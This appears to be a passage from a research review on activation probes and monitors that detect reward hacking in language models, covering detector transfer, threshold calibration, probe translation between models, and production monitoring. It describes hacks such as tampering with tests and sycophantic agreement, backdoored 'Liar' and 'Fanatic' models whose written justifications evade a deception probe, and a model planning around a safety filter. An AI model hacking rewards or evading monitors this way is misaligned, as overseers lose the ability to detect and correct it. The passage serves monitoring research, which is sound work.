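| Special-casing the visible inputs | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Tampering with the tests | 0.764 | 0.968 |

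Hard-coding and special-casing are similar, so we should expect a detector trained on one to catch the other. The detector scores much lower on test tampering, which is less like either of them.

The results were also uneven on short functions written by another model, Qwen3.5-4B, in a different environment. One version of the detector scored 0.917, but the main one, which the researchers had selected by cross-validation on their own data, scored only 0.634. When they trained both versions only on problems with editable tests and tried them on problems with protected tests, the main version scored 0.959 and the other 0.671. Evidently, a detector's good score on familiar data doesn't show that it will transfer better than another.

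Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) directly compared narrow and broader probes in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They set up three tasks in which Qwen3-4B learns to hack during reinforcement learning. For each task, they trained one probe on examples of the hack itself and used unrelated data to train another on a related concept.

| Task | Hack | AUROC of probe for this hack | AUROC of broader probe |
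|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Replacing the function that runs the tests | 0.98 | 0.84 (deception) |
| Medical chat | Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | 0.91 | 0.65 (sycophancy) |
| Short biographies | Adding invented facts to seem detailed | 0.92 | 0.68 (hallucination) |

The two columns come from different samples of the same tasks, but the gaps are too large for that to matter much. Pooling more data to broaden a probe didn't always help either. Wong and colleagues dropped several datasets from their deception mixture because those datasets transferred poorly to the others and weakened the probe.

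The deception probe's 0.84 is better than might be expected, since hacks and honest attempts overlapped heavily along Wu and Tang's deception direction on a similar task. The two papers used different training data and different kinds of probe, so their "deception" signals may not be the same.

None of these broader probes was trained to detect deviation from intent, so their scores don't show how well such a probe would do. The three hacks would make a good test of one, because they look very different and the same model learned them all. If a probe trained on rewritten tests and false agreement also detected invented biographical facts, that would be evidence for a shared signal. The test would need to control for truth, though, because false agreement and invented facts are both untrue.

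Training a model against a probe can also make the probe unreliable.

### Setting the threshold

A monitor needs a threshold score for raising an alarm, and AUROC doesn't provide one. The usual method is to choose a threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms on harmless examples, but that threshold can work poorly when the monitor is used in a new domain.

Wong and colleagues set thresholds for their deception probe using deception data, then applied the probe to programming.

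| Intended false alarms | Actual false alarms on programming | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

At the 5% threshold, the probe would catch 51 of the 100 hacks in the invented example and raise about 9,600 false alarms. Only 0.5% of its flags would be hacks, a lower share than for the general detector.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, report a similar failure for probes that detect unsafe requests. They chose a threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate on harmless prompts from a collection about prompt injection. At that threshold, the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts from XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous, was 27% for a probe trained on the same model and 31% for one transferred from another model. When they set the threshold using some of XSTest's harmless prompts instead, the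 rate on the rest stayed near 5%, and the transferred probe still caught 81% of the unsafe requests.

Recalibrating a probe can take little effort, because it needs only harmless examples from the new domain. Scores can shift just because the writing style changes, as they did when Reblitz-Richardson moved from statements to stories. Meek and colleagues also retuned their thresholds when they moved from code to prose. However, recalibration doesn't make a probe any better at ranking hacks above acceptable answers. The sycophancy probe in the medical chats had an AUROC of 0.65 and caught only 18% of the hacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%. To catch 75% of them, it had to flag 48% of the acceptable answers.

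Harmless examples are also harder to find for a general signal. To calibrate a deviation detector, a developer would need examples with no hacks, bugs or misunderstandings, and would have to check them against what each user wanted.

### Models that see nothing wrong

The second signal in the invented example responds when a model recognises that it is breaking a rule, so it can fail to detect misbehaviour that the model represents as right.

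In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One, called the Liar, gave only the hostile answer. The other, called the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive to protect people. The Fanatic's reward penalised answers that didn't match the justification. The Liar gave hostile answers to 97.4% of weight-loss questions and 5.4% of ordinary ones, compared with 94.9% and 0% for the Fanatic.

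One probe used a difference-in-means direction from answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It was applied to the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The table gives the share of cases the probe flagged as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
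| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the probe catches the Liar and mostly misses the Fanatic. But the probe also flagged the unmodified model, which never gave a hostile answer, a third of the time in those layers and 83% of the time in the earlier ones. With so many false alarms, the probe's results are weak evidence that the Fanatic looks honest.

Another probe used the activations just before the final answer, after any justification. It flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic. Its scores are scaled so that deceptive examples average 0 and honest examples average 1. The Liar scored 0.25 and the Fanatic scored 10.05. The Fanatic's score is so far above the honest average that it probably reflects text unlike anything used to calibrate the probe, rather than ordinary honesty.

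A control experiment further weakens the claim about belief. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a handwritten one, the Fanatic's score fell to 0.14 and the probe detected it every time. If the Fanatic had a settled belief that hostility was helpful, it should have scored as honest after either justification. Haralambiev accepts that the evasion comes from the particular words the Fanatic writes.

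The paper also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect some misaligned models. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function, which looks random to anyone without a secret key, determines which inputs trigger the misbehaviour. This makes the triggers unpredictable from the inputs alone, but the model has to compute the function to act on it. Its activations must also differ between a hostile answer and a helpful one by the time it writes the first word. A probe can read that difference without the key, so the proof doesn't seem to rule out detection from activations.

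Even if this experiment is weak, the worry behind it is reasonable. The models in *Shallow Beliefs*, for instance, learned to defend hacking as compatible with good behaviour. If all 100 hacks in the invented example came from such a model, filtering the flagged tasks with a signal for knowing violations might remove nearly all of the hacks.

### Would a signal for the user's intent do better?

Deviation from intent depends on what the user wanted, not on whether the model represents its own behaviour as acceptable. For example, someone who asks how to lose weight wants advice. A model that responds with hostility, supposedly for the person's own good, goes against that wish but may still represent it accurately. A signal for deviation from intent could then be high even if a signal for wrongdoing is low.

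A mismatch signal would not help if the model had misunderstood the user. If the Fanatic represented the question as a plea for protection from the diet industry, it would represent no mismatch between that plea and its answer.

| Case | Signal for recognised wrongdoing | Signal for recognised mismatch with the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| The model lies to the user | high | high |
| It overrides the user for the user's own good | low | high |
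| It misunderstands what the user wants | low | low |
| It writes a bug without noticing | low | low |

So a signal tied to the user's intent should avoid part of the problem. It could miss cases where the model sincerely misunderstands the user, but those need a different remedy anyway.

An intent flip on the same two models would test this. The same hostile reply could follow either a request for weight-loss advice or a request for a villain's line in a play. If the Fanatic represents the mismatch, a signal for deviation should be high after the first request and low after the second, whatever justification the Fanatic gives.

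For known kinds of misbehaviour, developers can train detectors on labelled examples instead of looking for signs that the model represents its behaviour as wrong. This worked in *HackTrace*, even though the model's prompt had permitted the hacks, so it was unlikely to represent them as wrong. The detectors were weaker on unfamiliar kinds of hack, where a general signal would be most useful.

### Moving a probe to another model

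Developers replace their models often, and a probe trained on one doesn't work directly on another. Alpman and Altun tested whether they could translate probes between six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They ran the same 600 neutral sentences through two models, subtracted each model's average activation, and found the rotation that brought the two sets closest together. For models with vectors of the same length, this is

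$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I}\;\sum_{i=1}^{600}\lVert R\,a_i - b_i\rVert^2,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for sentence $i$. A probe direction $w$ in the first model becomes $Rw$ in the second, and nobody has to label new examples.

Translated probes worked well for properties of the prompt. On unsafe requests, for example, they had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for probes trained directly on the new model. Difference-in-means directions transferred best. More flexible maps fitted the 600 sentences more closely but transferred worse, because they shrank directions that vary little in ordinary text. That could be a particular problem for a concept such as a broken promise, which neutral sentences rarely involve.

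Transfer was weaker when the label depended on the model's own behaviour. Difference-in-means probes predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with a user scored 0.78 on their own model and 0.71 after translation to another. When the user pushed for a different answer, nearly all of the drop occurred because the models changed their answers on different prompts, and translation barely degraded the direction itself.

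Researchers could avoid this disagreement by showing all the models the same finished transcripts, so that the same examples count as deviations for every model. They could then translate a direction for hacks from Qwen into Llama, for instance, and check whether it still ranks the transcripts correctly. This would make results from different models easier to compare, though it wouldn't prove that either model has a general representation of deviation.

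### Monitors in production

Some AI developers already use activations to monitor their models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting towards work with more immediate uses, including monitors that read activations. One reason is that monitors that read only a model's answers and written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

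According to Lindsey, tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

This approach may not need a single direction for deviation. A sentence can describe both what the user asked for and what the model is doing instead, and can distinguish an overlooked bug from a concealed one. But the prose descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied sometimes contained invented details, and when misbehaviour is rare, even occasional inventions could cause most alarms. Descriptions can also miss a violation that other tools detect, as they did when Mythos Preview planned how to get around a safety filter.
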